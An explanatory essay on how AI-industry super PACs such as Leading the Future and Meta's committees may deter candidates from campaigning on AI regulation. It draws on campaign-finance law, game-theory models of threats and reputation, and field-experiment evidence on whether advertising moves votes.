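# Industry super PACs as a deterrent to candidates who campaign on AI regulation

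## What super PACs may do, and how the AI industry came to fund them

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, as long as it neither gives money to candidates nor coordinates its spending with them. In August 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future to help politicians who want light regulation of AI and oppose those who want more. The network can afford to spend millions of dollars against one candidate for Congress, but not in most of the 435 House districts, let alone in the thousands of races for state legislatures. It may not need to spend that widely if the threat of such spending keeps other candidates from campaigning on AI regulation.

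Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect harm if they do. It works only if the target believes that whoever makes the threat has the money and motive to carry it out. An AI industry super PAC's ability to deter candidates therefore depends partly on what the law allows it to do and how much money it has.

### The law on outside spending

American law distinguishes contributions to a candidate from independent expenditures, which are money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, upholding limits on contributions to candidates and striking down limits on what individuals spend on political advocacy. In the Court's view, only preventing corruption or the appearance of it can justify either kind of limit. In January 2010, the Court held in *Citizens United v. Federal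 Election Commission* that independent expenditures do not corrupt, even when a corporation makes them.

That ruling covered spending but did not settle how much a donor could give to the group doing it. SpeechNow.org, a small association, wanted to run advertisements against two sitting politicians whom its members thought weak on free speech. The advertisements would have cost about $12,000 to make and $400,000 to air often enough for viewers to see them ten times. One supporter was ready to give $110,000, but federal law capped what a person could give to a political committee at $5,000 a year.

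In March 2010 all nine appeals judges who heard *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* ruled that the cap could not apply to SpeechNow (Sentelle, 2010). Chief Judge David Sentelle, writing for the court, reasoned that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that makes only independent expenditures, since the candidate has received nothing for which to return a favour. The government therefore had no interest to weigh against the donors' freedom of speech, so the court did not have to measure how much speech was at stake. The same judges upheld the reporting rules, which is why anyone can look up who funds a super PAC. According to *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws, told two more groups that July that they could raise unlimited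 sums on the same terms.

The judges considered whether spending on a politician's behalf could buy favours from him. A group can also spend against one politician so that others will take note. Sentelle's argument does not depend on that possibility, and the rule he laid down does not prevent it.

Donations made directly to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money, remain capped. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 in total for the primary and general, which count as separate elections, according to Covington's *FEC raises contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025). A traditional PAC that has qualified as a "multicandidate" committee could give $5,000 per election, according to Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025).

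Because of the cap, a candidate who faces $10 million of hostile advertising in a primary needs about 2,860 donors giving the maximum to raise the same amount, while a super PAC can quickly raise it from two or three people. The candidate's one advantage is that broadcasters must sell campaigns airtime at their lowest rate in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay market rates. The candidate's wealthy friends can also fund a super PAC, but they are not allowed to consult the candidate on how to use it.

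Nonprofit advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" organisations, can take unlimited gifts and generally need not name their donors to the public. They can praise or attack a candidate by name in an "issue ad". According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026), a group that avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" must report only its total fundraising to the tax authorities each year. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, and the public then sees the nonprofit's name but not those of its donors.

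### Why primaries and safe seats matter

Most House districts are safe seats, where one party is almost sure to win in November. In a safe seat, the dominant party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. About one in five eligible voters took part in the 2022 midterm primaries, counting both parties together.

Money goes further in a small electorate. If 80,000 people vote in a party's House primary, a plausible number, an outside group that spends $5 million is spending over $60 per voter. In a crowded field, the winner may need well under half of the votes, so a modest shift can decide the result. Voters also cannot choose by party, since all the candidates belong to the same one.

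Primaries in safe seats also let an industry group oppose a candidate without helping the other party. Spending against a Democrat in November helps a Republican and may make the group less welcome among Democrats. If the group instead helps one Democrat defeat another in the primary for a safe Democratic seat, the balance in Congress stays the same, and the party's leaders have less reason to retaliate. An incumbent in such a seat, though safe from the opposing party, can still lose to a well-funded challenger from her own.

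Leading the Future's first declared target, Alex Bores, fits this description closely. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running in a crowded primary for an open, heavily Democratic House seat in Manhattan.

### The state laws and the push to override them

Bores's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York's governor signed it in December 2025, on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. California had adopted that law, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, three months earlier. Both laws concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and place their main duties on the few large companies that develop them.

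SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They may not punish employees who warn about these risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

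The RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a company to get a licence or state approval before releasing a model.

These are modest burdens for companies of this size. The industry objects more broadly to the number of legislatures that might each write a law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's main request as a single national framework in place of fifty state regimes. Companies argue that fifty regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. A national framework would involve preemption, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same subject.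 A strict federal standard would replace the state rules with stronger ones, while a weak standard would mostly remove them. NOTUS treated the phrase "national regulatory framework for AI" as an industry euphemism for blocking the states.

Congress had considered preemption before the super PACs existed. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. A second attempt that year also failed. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, noted that the moratorium's backers had by then signalled they would try again. The industry therefore entered the 2026 midterms without enough votes in Congress for preemption, and two large states were already regulating AI.

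### Leading the Future

The super PAC network Leading the Future announced a $100 million effort in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that it would back friendly candidates of both parties in national and state races, oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, and begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead the network. Moffatt runs a Republican consulting firm and was a digital director for Mitt Romney. Vlasto has worked for two prominent New York Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, which spent heavily against a few of that industry's critics in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz was also among Fairshake's largest donors. The founders of Leading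 the Future said openly that they hoped to repeat Fairshake's success, which anyone in politics who remembered 2024 would have understood as a warning to the AI industry's critics.

The network uses separate committees for each party. Leading the Future is the lead super PAC and mostly passes money on. Think Big spends for and against Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. This lets the same donors appeal to audiences hostile to each other. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. The tracker in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* also lists a late addition, Building the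 Future, which supports candidates friendly to data centres and began advertising in mid-October 2026.

One firm and one couple gave all but $100,000 of the $75.1 million in contributions that the lead super PAC, Leading the Future, has disclosed. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for its first months lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in August 2025, half of it credited to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each in September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The next filing (Leading the Future, 2026) records another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, received in February 2026. The super PAC's party arms also received smaller gifts directly. Think Big received $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, and American Mission received $250,000 from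 a company of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

Press reports give very different totals for the network because they mix what donors promised, what committees received and what committees spent. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (April 2026) reported the highest total the network has claimed. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) adds up the lead super PAC's filings.

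| Sum | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Amount announced at the launch | August 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| $125 million | "Raised" by all the groups, by the network's own account | End of 2025 | NOTUS |
| $50.3 million | Received by the lead super PAC | End of 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Over $140 million | "Raised" by all the groups, by the network's own account | April 2026 | Axios |
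| $75.5 million | Received by the lead super PAC, with interest | End of March 2026 | Transformer |
| About $52 million | Paid out by the lead super PAC, mostly to its own arms | Early November 2026 | Koltai |
| $37.3 million | Independent expenditures by the network's super PACs | Late November 2026 | Citation Needed |

Even careful trackers get these totals wrong. Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, but the filings add up to about $75 million. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million seems to include one $5 million transfer twice, once when donors gave the money to the lead super PAC and again when the lead super PAC passed it to Think Big. An earlier version of Citation Needed's tally gave $75.8 million, which matches the filings.

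A good part of the $125 million had probably been promised but not yet paid. The network claimed to have raised that sum by the end of 2025 and to have $70 million in hand, which implies that it had already spent $55 million. Yet its three federal super PACs, apart from transfers to one another, had paid out little more than $1 million. Andreessen Horowitz's February gift of $25 million had yet to arrive, and Brockman was planning another of the same size, which he later cancelled. Those two sums would nearly close the gap. By April, the network's stated total had risen by somewhat over $15 million since the new year, although the lead super PAC alone had taken in $25 million, so some of that money had probably been counted in the 2025 total. Some of the $125 million may also have gone to Build American AI, a nonprofit that could have received and spent large sums out of public view, though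 its only recorded gift from the lead super PAC in 2025 was $500,000. This account is inferred from round numbers, and the nonprofit's books could show it to be wrong.

The discrepancy matters for deterrence because a threat's effect depends on what its target believes. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill is far more likely to have seen the $125 million in a headline than to have read an FEC filing. The network also made its threat early. By the end of 2025, it had already declared Bores a target, but the filings show that its lead super PAC had made no independent expenditures and that Think Big still held nearly $5.4 million of the $5.5 million it had received.

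A few months after Leading the Future launched, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started a rival network called Public First. It supports candidates who favour regulation, and its backers include Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Some totals for "AI money" combine the two sides. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on election spending, counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's gifts to the pro-regulation side.

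### Meta's groups

Meta, the owner of Facebook, stayed outside the network and set up its own. It put $65 million into four super PACs focused mainly on state politics, where legislators were writing AI laws while Congress argued over whether to override them. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and a California group $20 million. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relayed *New York Times* reporting that the groups backed both Democrats and Republicans in primaries, particularly in states considering AI legislation or a halt to new data centres. Leading the Future has also moved into state politics on a smaller scale, with $3 million for a state-level committee in Florida. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that by August 2026 super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate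 were putting money into state elections.

State races are cheaper than races for Congress, so a sum that would matter little in a Senate campaign can dominate a state assembly race. With $65 million to spend on state races, Meta could threaten many legislators at once. But the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to the company in July and August 2026, and the California group returned $3 million in August, which left $40 million. Anastasakos describes the original sum as a pledge, but a committee can refund only money it has received. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and declined to explain them.

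## Formal models: how a threat to spend can work without spending

If donations buy favourable policy, companies should give far more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder returned to it in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Congress's auditors estimated, for example, that federal subsidies and import barriers were worth over $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, yet the industry's political committees gave only $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. If the donations bought the policy, each dollar returned about $700. It is hard to see why the producers did not give more, or why the companies that buy sugar did not outbid them.

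Donations may buy very little, as Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued. Many of the studies they reviewed found no significant link between donations and votes in Congress, and the three suggested that people give to campaigns much as they pay for other things they enjoy. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013) summarises Ansolabehere's later position that a few firms get a great deal for very little, many others get nothing, and the average return is modest. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, in *Quid Pro Quo?*, found that firms do not systematically benefit when a candidate they funded wins.

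Or perhaps donors have influence that donation records miss. Battaglini found that members of Congress became less likely to win later elections after one of their top donors died. The size of the donor's own gifts did not explain the effect, which probably came from losing the donor's friends and fundraising contacts. A threat to fund a politician's opponent would be even harder to find in the records, because the donor doesn't have to spend the money if the threat works.

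### How a threat can replace a donation

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models threats to spend. Earlier models treated a donation as a deal between a donor and one candidate, who gave support in return for money. In this model, what the donor gives a candidate also depends on what her opponent does.

The model has two candidates, who want only to win, and one interest group. The group cares about a single policy, such as a tariff, and does not mind which candidate wins as long as the winner supports it. Chamon and Kaplan call this a special interest group. Voters dislike the policy. The group first announces how much it will give each candidate for every combination of positions the two might take. The candidates then decide, at the same time, how far to support the policy. The group pays what it promised, and the election follows.

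The deciding voter chooses candidate A over candidate B if

b + ε + W(τ_A) − W(τ_B) + m_A − m_B > 0

Here b is A's initial lead, ε is a random swing in opinion, τ is a candidate's support for the group's policy, W(τ) is the voter's (negative) view of that support, and m is the money a candidate has to spend. Because money and unpopular positions enter the same sum, a candidate can make up for an unpopular position if it brings her enough money or keeps enough money away from her opponent.

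Suppose the group can give at most $10,000 to either of two candidates, A and B. Supporting the group's policy loses a candidate votes, and her support is measured by the money she would need to win them back. If A refuses to support the policy, the group gives $10,000 to B, which hurts A as much as providing $10,000 worth of support would. A is therefore willing to provide up to that much support without receiving a contribution. B faces the same threat, so in a close race, where either might win, the group gets $10,000 worth of support from each candidate without paying either.

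If A is well ahead, her support matters more to the group than B's, and the group may pay her for extra support. Suppose it offers her $2,000 for cooperating, while still threatening to give B $10,000 if she refuses. Cooperating is now worth $12,000 to her, so she will give that much support. The threat against B becomes weaker. A gets $2,000 whatever B does, so B's refusal would give her only $8,000 more, and B gives only $8,000 worth of support. The group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, and the donation records show only the $2,000.

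Chamon and Kaplan applied this reasoning to sugar. Eleven of the industry's 17 PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could then give one candidate for a primary and general election combined. Each of the 435 House winners could therefore have faced $110,000 in donations to an opponent. Across all districts, these potential donations total $48 million, 40 times what the sugar PACs actually gave to House candidates.

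That sum counts the same reserves 435 times. This is reasonable if hardly anyone refuses, since the group then needs its money only once or twice. But the 17 PACs together had $800,000 in reserve, so if 100 members had refused at once, the industry could have given each opponent only about $8,000. Leading the Future has the same limit, since its lead super PAC's $75.1 million comes to about $173,000 per House district. Candidates would be much safer if they all defied the group together, but none of them can be sure that the others will.

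### What the model predicts, and the donation data

When a special interest group does donate, the model predicts that it will never give to both candidates in a race. If it gave $2,000 to one and $1,000 to the other, it could get the same support by giving the first $1,000 and the second nothing. The model also predicts that the group will give mainly to candidates who are almost sure to win, and rely on threats in close races. Groups that care who wins, which Chamon and Kaplan call general interest groups, should instead put their money into close races, where it is most likely to change the result.

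To test this, they used federal records of PAC donations in House general elections from 1984 to 1990. They counted a PAC as a special interest group if it gave each party between 25 and 75 percent of its money, and as a general interest group if it gave more than 75 percent to one party. Special interest PACs often gave to both parties but very rarely to both candidates in one race. Even in the 38 closest races, only 7.4 percent of their money went to matching gifts to opposing candidates. Standard models predict an even split in such races, so the figure would be 100 percent.

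The other predictions also held. In 2010 dollars, candidates who won over 60 percent of the vote received an average of about $182,000 from special interest PACs, compared with $133,000 for candidates in closer races. General interest PACs gave $112,000 to the easy winners and $161,000 to the others.

These results count against the standard models, but they are weak evidence of threats. A lobbyist who only wants access to officeholders would also give to likely winners and would not annoy them by funding their opponents. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example of punishment is the tobacco industry, whose PACs reduced the share of their money going to Democrats from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against the industry. The two largest tobacco PACs still gave mostly to safe winners, so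 they were probably not just trying to elect more Republicans. But they may have been rewarding politicians who supported the industry rather than punishing those who opposed it.

The threat model could explain the finding of Fowler and colleagues. If a threat works on both candidates in a close race, the firm gets the same policy whoever wins, so it gains nothing extra when the candidate it funded wins. Studies that compare winners who took a firm's money with winners who did not would miss this kind of influence.

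In this model, a lower limit on donations weakens the group's threat and so reduces its influence, but the group may give more because it has to pay for support that it used to get for free. Chamon and Kaplan expected the 2010 court rulings, which freed outside spending from such limits, to increase the influence of interest groups, though the largest groups might spend less because their threats alone could be enough. Low spending by a super PAC may therefore mean either that it has little influence or that its threat is working.

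The model includes only one interest group and only general elections, so it leaves out rival donors and primaries, which both matter for AI. Chamon and Kaplan note that groups often punish politicians in primaries. In a primary with ten candidates, money spent to help one does limited damage to each of the other nine, so a group that wants to punish a particular candidate has more reason to attack her directly.

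### A worked example with a rival donor

The following example simplifies the model, uses invented numbers and adds a rival donor. Two candidates each have an even chance of winning, and an industry group wants them to oppose AI regulation. If only one does, her chance of winning falls by c percentage points because voters dislike the position, but rises by s points because the group spends money to help her. If both or neither do, voters cannot choose between them on this issue and the group spends nothing.

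Let c be 2 and s be 5. The table gives the change in a candidate's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| | Opponent adopts | Opponent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate adopts | 0 | +3 |
| Candidate refuses | −3 | 0 |

Each candidate is three points better off if she adopts the group's position, whatever her opponent does. So both adopt it, each still has an even chance of winning, and the group spends nothing. Chamon and Kaplan compared this to the prisoner's dilemma in *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), an earlier version of their paper. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example in game theory of two people who each act sensibly and both end up worse off. The comparison fits candidates who would both have preferred to support regulation, because each gives up her own view and gains no advantage over the other.

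Now suppose a donor who favours regulation will help a candidate who refuses the group's position if her opponent adopts it. This donor's money cancels r of the group's s points. Being the only candidate to adopt the position now changes a candidate's chance of winning by s − r − c, so candidates adopt it only if s − r is greater than c.

| Case | s | r | c | Gain from adopting alone | What both candidates do |
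|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry group only | 5 | 0 | 2 | +3 | Adopt |
| Rival donor | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Refuse |
| Issue that matters more to voters | 5 | 0 | 6 | −1 | Refuse |

With r at 4, the industry's help is worth only one point, which does not make up for the two points the candidate loses by taking the position. In this example, the rival donor needs to cancel just over three points of the industry group's help, rather than match its money in full, because voters' dislike of the position already hurts the candidate.

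The last case has no rival donor, but AI regulation has become more salient, meaning that voters give it more weight when they choose a candidate. Opposing regulation now loses a candidate six points, more than the group's help can win back. Advertising or news coverage that makes voters care about AI can therefore protect candidates without any spending on their behalf, provided that most of those voters want regulation.

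In all three cases the group spends nothing, whether both candidates give in or both refuse. The rival donor does not have to spend anything either, as long as candidates believe that it would. One therefore cannot tell from spending totals alone whether a threat has worked, and has to compare the positions candidates take with those they would have taken without the threat.

The group can also ask candidates only to stay silent on regulation. A candidate might lose votes by opposing regulation openly but hardly any by keeping quiet about it, so c may be close to zero. If c is half a point, the rival donor would have to cancel more than 4.5 of the group's five points. Candidates are therefore much easier to frighten into silence than into opposing regulation. The effect of the threat is also harder to detect when candidates stay silent, because most would have said little about AI anyway.

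### Why a group might overspend on one race

So far, candidates have believed the threat. But if a candidate defies it, the group has to decide whether to spend the money. One seat out of 435 may not be worth $10 million to an industry. If candidates realise this, they have no reason to fear the threat.

The economist Reinhard Selten described the same problem in business in the 1970s. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A price war hurts both, and the chain would rather share. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

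Selten showed that fully rational players would not behave this way. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, knowing this, opens a shop. In the 19th town, the chain would fight only to deter the rival in the 20th. But that rival will open a shop regardless, so the chain shares again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. This result is called the chain-store paradox because hardly anyone would expect a real company to behave like that.

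*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that the result changes if rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. A chain without that preference gets 0 if it shares a market, loses 1 in a price war, and earns more than 1 if the rival stays away. The rival gets 0 if it stays away, gains b (a number between 0 and 1) if the chain shares the market, and loses 1 − b in a price war.

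An ordinary chain now has a reason to imitate a tough one. If it ever shares a market, everyone learns that it is not tough, and all later rivals open shops. A price war costs it 1 today but protects its profits in many other towns. Rivals understand this, so they stay away while many towns remain, even if they think the chain is probably bluffing.

A rival stays away if the chance that the chain is tough is greater than b^n, where n is the number of towns left, including the rival's own. If b is one half and the chance is one in ten, the first 17 of the 20 rivals stay away without a price war. Even if the chance is one in a thousand, rivals stay away as long as ten or more towns remain.

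In the super PAC case, each town is a race, and a candidate who campaigns on AI regulation is opening a shop. The group may be willing to spend far more on one race than the seat is worth, because candidates elsewhere are watching. This is one possible explanation for the crypto industry's attack on Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, and for Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores. Bores could not undo the AI law he had written, so attacking him made most sense as a warning to others.

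Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions from a model with a different kind of doubt, in which rivals suspect that the company may be following a fixed rule of always fighting. They found that a reputation for fighting is worth more if the company can use it more often or sooner. Such a reputation would therefore be worth more to an industry that expects many battles over AI laws in Congress and the states. If Congress enacted lasting preemption, the industry would have less use for its reputation, and its threats would become less believable as enactment approached.

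In the same model, a company that always fights will face only a few challengers, however many towns there are. If every rival could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as from an unopposed shop, and rivals think there is roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company always fights, at most four will ever challenge it. Milgrom and Roberts also allow for rivals with such poor alternatives that they open a shop even when certain of a price war. A politician already identified with AI regulation may be in that position.

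The company only has to make opening a shop less attractive to rivals than their alternatives, even if it doesn't drive them out of business. Similarly, a candidate who wins despite a super PAC's attacks may still deter others if they see that her campaign was expensive and miserable. If the attacks bring her donations and publicity, they may encourage others instead.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. They had deliberately made reputations easy to destroy, which makes them more valuable. They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right kind of doubt. Game theory cannot determine what candidates believe about a super PAC. The models also assume that everyone sees each fight and understands what it was about, but in politics this is often untrue. A candidate may lose for many reasons, and observers may disagree about whether the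 super PAC's money had much to do with it.

### When the other side also has a reputation

A candidate usually runs in one race at a time, so she gains little from a reputation for standing up to super PACs. A network of donors that supports regulation in many races has more to gain. Kreps and Wilson examined a version in which the chain repeatedly faces the same rival, and each is unsure how tough the other is. The rival now wants to look tough too, which leads to a game of chicken. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if both are almost certainly losing money. Eventually, any player who is only pretending to be tough gives up.

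In the worked example, the rival donor made the threat fail at no cost because everyone knew in advance how much each side would spend. When neither side knows how far the other will go, counter-spending can lead to a long and expensive fight, especially in the early races. Heavy spending by both sides may therefore mean that the industry's threat is no longer enough on its own to deter candidates, but it does not show who will win.

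In this version, whether the rival gives up at the start depends partly on what each side stands to gain. The more the chain earns when its rival stays away, relative to the cost of a price war, the more likely the rival is to give up. An industry that expects to save billions of dollars by avoiding regulation would have this advantage over donors who care less about the outcome. Donors who care just as much, or who are willing to lose money for a cause, are harder to deter.

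### Four conditions for deterrence

For a threat of this kind to keep a candidate from supporting AI regulation, four things must be true:

1. The money can move votes. If the group's advertising barely changes the result, s is close to zero and the threat is empty. Experiments have measured how much such advertising does.
2. Candidates believe that the group has the means and the motive to spend it against them.
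3. The spending depends on the candidate's position on AI. If the group would oppose her anyway, because of her party or her past votes, she gains nothing by giving in. If she does not know what provoked an attack on someone else, she cannot learn from it how to avoid one.
4. Giving in costs the candidate less than fighting. In the example, this means that c is less than s − r. The cost of giving in can include more than lost votes, since she may also lose donors and volunteers, or care about the issue herself.

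If any of these conditions fails, the threat should not change what the candidate does. A rival donor mainly affects the fourth condition, by raising r. It may also affect the second if candidates start to doubt that the industry will keep paying for expensive races it loses.

### Influence without a threat

Justin Fox and Lawrence Rothenberg proposed a simpler explanation in *Influence without Bribes* (2011). In their model, the group wants to help elect politicians who share its views, and it makes no offers or threats. It does not know exactly what an incumbent believes, so it watches what she does in office and then decides whom to support. Knowing this, the incumbent moves her policies closer to what the group wants so that it will think she shares its views.

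The group's threat is credible because the group never has to act against its own interests to carry it out. When it spends against a politician, it does so because it prefers her opponent. Investigators would find no bargain between the group and the politician because there was none. An AI company's executives could truthfully say that they only support candidates they agree with, and legislators might still weaken AI bills to stay on good terms with them.

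Chamon and Kaplan object that models of this type, in which the group acts after the politician, predict no donations at all, although interest groups do give money, much of it to safe winners. The explanation also works best for politicians whose views are still unclear. Someone who has spent years writing AI laws will not convince the industry that she is secretly on its side. Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Helping Friends or Influencing Foes*, add that donors have private information too. In their model, politicians can also learn about the policy itself from a donation, so a legislator who changes her mind after an AI company gets involved may have been persuaded rather than frightened of its spending.

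Publicity helps distinguish these explanations. A group that wants to frighten other candidates has good reason to name its targets months in advance and boast about how much money it has, while a group that only wants to elect its friends has little reason to do either. Leading the Future's early announcement about Bores therefore fits deterrence better. But a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill would look much the same in either case, and she may not know herself whether she did it to avoid the group's opposition or to win its support.

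## Experiments: do outside advertisements move votes, and do legislators react to threats?

It is hard to tell whether a super PAC's money worked by comparing the races where it spent with those where it did not, because super PACs choose their races and often back candidates who were going to win anyway. Researchers get around this problem with field experiments and quasi-experiments. In a field experiment, they randomly choose which voters receive a leaflet, phone call or visit during a real campaign, then compare how those voters and the others vote. In a quasi-experiment, they compare similar sets of voters who were exposed to different amounts of campaigning because of an accident of law or geography. Most of this research tests the first condition for deterrence, that the money can move votes. There is much less evidence on how politicians react when they feel threatened.

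### General elections and primaries

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections. In the two months before a general election, the average effect on which candidate people supported was about zero. Their best guess was that a campaign changes the vote of one in 800 people it contacts, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

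Earlier experiments measured face-to-face persuasion only roughly, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies with Working America, a group that canvasses door to door. After adding the new results from the last two months before a general election to the earlier ones, they estimated that a personal visit or call gained a candidate 0.58 percentage points among the people it reached. The 95 percent confidence interval was −0.5 to 1.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

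Campaigning earlier in the year often had an effect, but the effect faded. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomise the timing of its television advertising across 18 media markets, many months before the election. His support rose by about five points where the advertisements ran, but the gain disappeared within a week or two. Similar advertising closer to the election had no detectable effect.

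Kalla and Broockman expected campaigns to persuade more people in primaries, because voters there cannot rely on party labels. A leaflet drop in North Carolina supports this explanation. Canvassers offered voters leaflets on the race for governor, where the candidates had party labels, and on a state Supreme Court race, where they did not. The leaflets raised support for the favoured court candidate by about nine points. In the governor's race the estimated effect was three or four points, too small to distinguish from zero.

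In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, Working America's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a survey of voters a week later. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but by then it was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

The other primary experiments provide weaker evidence than Kalla and Broockman's description of "clear significant effects" suggests. Seven estimates, none of which involved television, average about 4.5 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The largest come from a single county commissioner race, in which the candidate's own visits seemed to add 42 points, give or take 19, according to Kalla and Broockman's appendix. Pennsylvania's 2002 Democratic primary for governor, a $30 million contest, was much more like a race that would attract a super PAC. Mail and phone calls there added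 2.3 points, give or take 3.8. The most precise of the seven estimates is 1.4 points, from campaign mail.

Outside spending can probably do more damage in a primary than in a general election, but nobody has measured the difference well. Campaigns have still sometimes moved votes in general elections when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaigns had paid for surveys to find the voters who would mind. In one such experiment, mail moved support by 3.9 points. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, so an industry group using this method would usually have to attack a candidate over an issue other than AI regulation.

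### Television advertising

*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compares neighbouring counties in different television markets. Federal rules assign almost every American county to one market, and cable companies must carry that market's local stations. Fayette and Shelby, two neighbouring rural counties in Illinois, have similar populations and incomes, but Fayette gets its stations from St. Louis and Shelby from the Champaign, Springfield and Decatur area. In the last 60 days before the 2008 election, the St. Louis stations aired thousands of presidential advertisements, while Shelby's stations aired fewer than 20. Campaigns buy time for a whole market and give little weight to counties at its edge, so such differences in advertising between neighbouring counties are close to random.

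Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such neighbours across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. If the average adult saw 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about half a percentage point.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including 3,859 for the House. They counted how many more advertisements local stations aired for one side than for the other in the last two months of the campaign. They compared border counties and also followed all the counties in their data over time, and the two approaches gave similar results. The table shows both estimates as a range.

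| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 extra airings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Advertising has a larger effect in races for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys, 15 percent of people could not place presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, but 47 percent could not place House candidates. The effects are still small. In an average county, local stations aired about 450 advertisements for the Democratic House candidate and 375 for the Republican. An advantage of 1,000 airings, more than both candidates' airings combined, would gain a candidate less than one point of the vote.

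These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's average of about zero, since most field experiments are too small to detect an effect of under one point. An effect of that size can still decide a close race. Suppose two candidates are each expected to win half the vote, and forecasts come within five points of the result about two times in three. An attack that lowers one candidate's vote share by one point reduces her chance of winning from 50 percent to about 42. If she were expected to win 58 percent of the vote, the same attack would reduce her chance only from about 95 percent to 92. A modest advertising campaign is therefore a much greater threat to a candidate in a close race than to one with a comfortable lead.

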